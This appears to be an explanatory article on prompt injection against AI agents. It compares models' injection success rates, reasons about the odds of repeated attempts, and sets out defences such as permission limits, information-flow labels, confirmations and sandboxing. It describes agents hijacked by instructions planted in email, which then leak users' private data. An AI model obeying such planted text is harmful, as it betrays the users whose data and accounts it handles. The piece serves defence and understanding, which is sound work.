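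Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for the system card it released in July 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports how the model compared with others on an indirect prompt injection benchmark.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | n/a | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
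| Muse Spark (Meta) | n/a | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | n/a | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | n/a | 20.8% |

The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol is far higher than the 0.05% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. The number of attempts can't explain the gap, since at a 0.05% success rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is less than 1%. OpenAI's figure is for direct injections by an attacker whose methods the model had trained on. The higher figure comes from a competitor's system card, so both sources have an interest in the result.

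The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. The tests also ran Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own software, so they don't show how it would perform in another company's browser agent.

More recently, Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI announced the model's scores on 7 October, with 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. If 97.13% is the chance of resisting one attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 35% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because repeated attempts on the same target tend to fail together, as they did with Opus 4.5. Even so, a persistent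 attacker can have a good chance of success against a model that scores 97%.

### Limiting what the agent may do

A detector has to recognise malicious text in any wording, and the attacker can keep rewriting the text until it passes. A permission limit instead restricts what the agent can do. If the agent tries to send an email, for example, ordinary software outside the model checks whether the rules allow it. The software applies the same rules even if planted text prompted the request. Munirathinam also distinguishes detectors, which judge whether an input is malicious, from controls that confine a model after an attack has succeeded.

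Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm from prompt injection, even if the model remains as easy to fool. Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 people who use the same agent, and the agent follows the planted instructions 2% of the time, so 200 agents are hijacked. If the agents can email anyone, 200 people lose private data. If the software asks users to approve every new recipient, and they wrongly approve 10% of requests, 20 people lose data. If the agents can read email but have no way to send anything out, nobody does.

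Following this reasoning, OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires a login. A logged-out agent can't open the user's inbox, so it would never have read the resignation email. The agent also asks for confirmation before some important actions, such as a purchase, and OpenAI lists sandboxing, which isolates the software the agent runs, as another protection. Confirmations are the weakest of these protections because they depend on users reading what they approve.

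Other systems try to set limits automatically. Shi and colleagues recommend combining model training with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as untrusted. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft developed FIDES to block indirect injections by controlling how information flows. FIDES labels the inputs to the model and its tools by confidentiality and trustworthiness. A rule based on such labels could stop an agent that has read a stranger's email from sending confidential data to a new address, whatever the email contained. The rule gives a firm guarantee, but only for the actions it covers and only if the labels are right.

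Permission limits can't prevent harm that the task's own permissions allow. An agent that can only summarise email can still give a false summary, and one that can write only to colleagues can still send them something embarrassing. The hardest case is an agent that reads invoices from strangers and pays them, because it needs the permissions an attacker wants to exploit. A spending cap would limit the loss from each mistake, and the operator could have someone check the account number before any payment to a new supplier.
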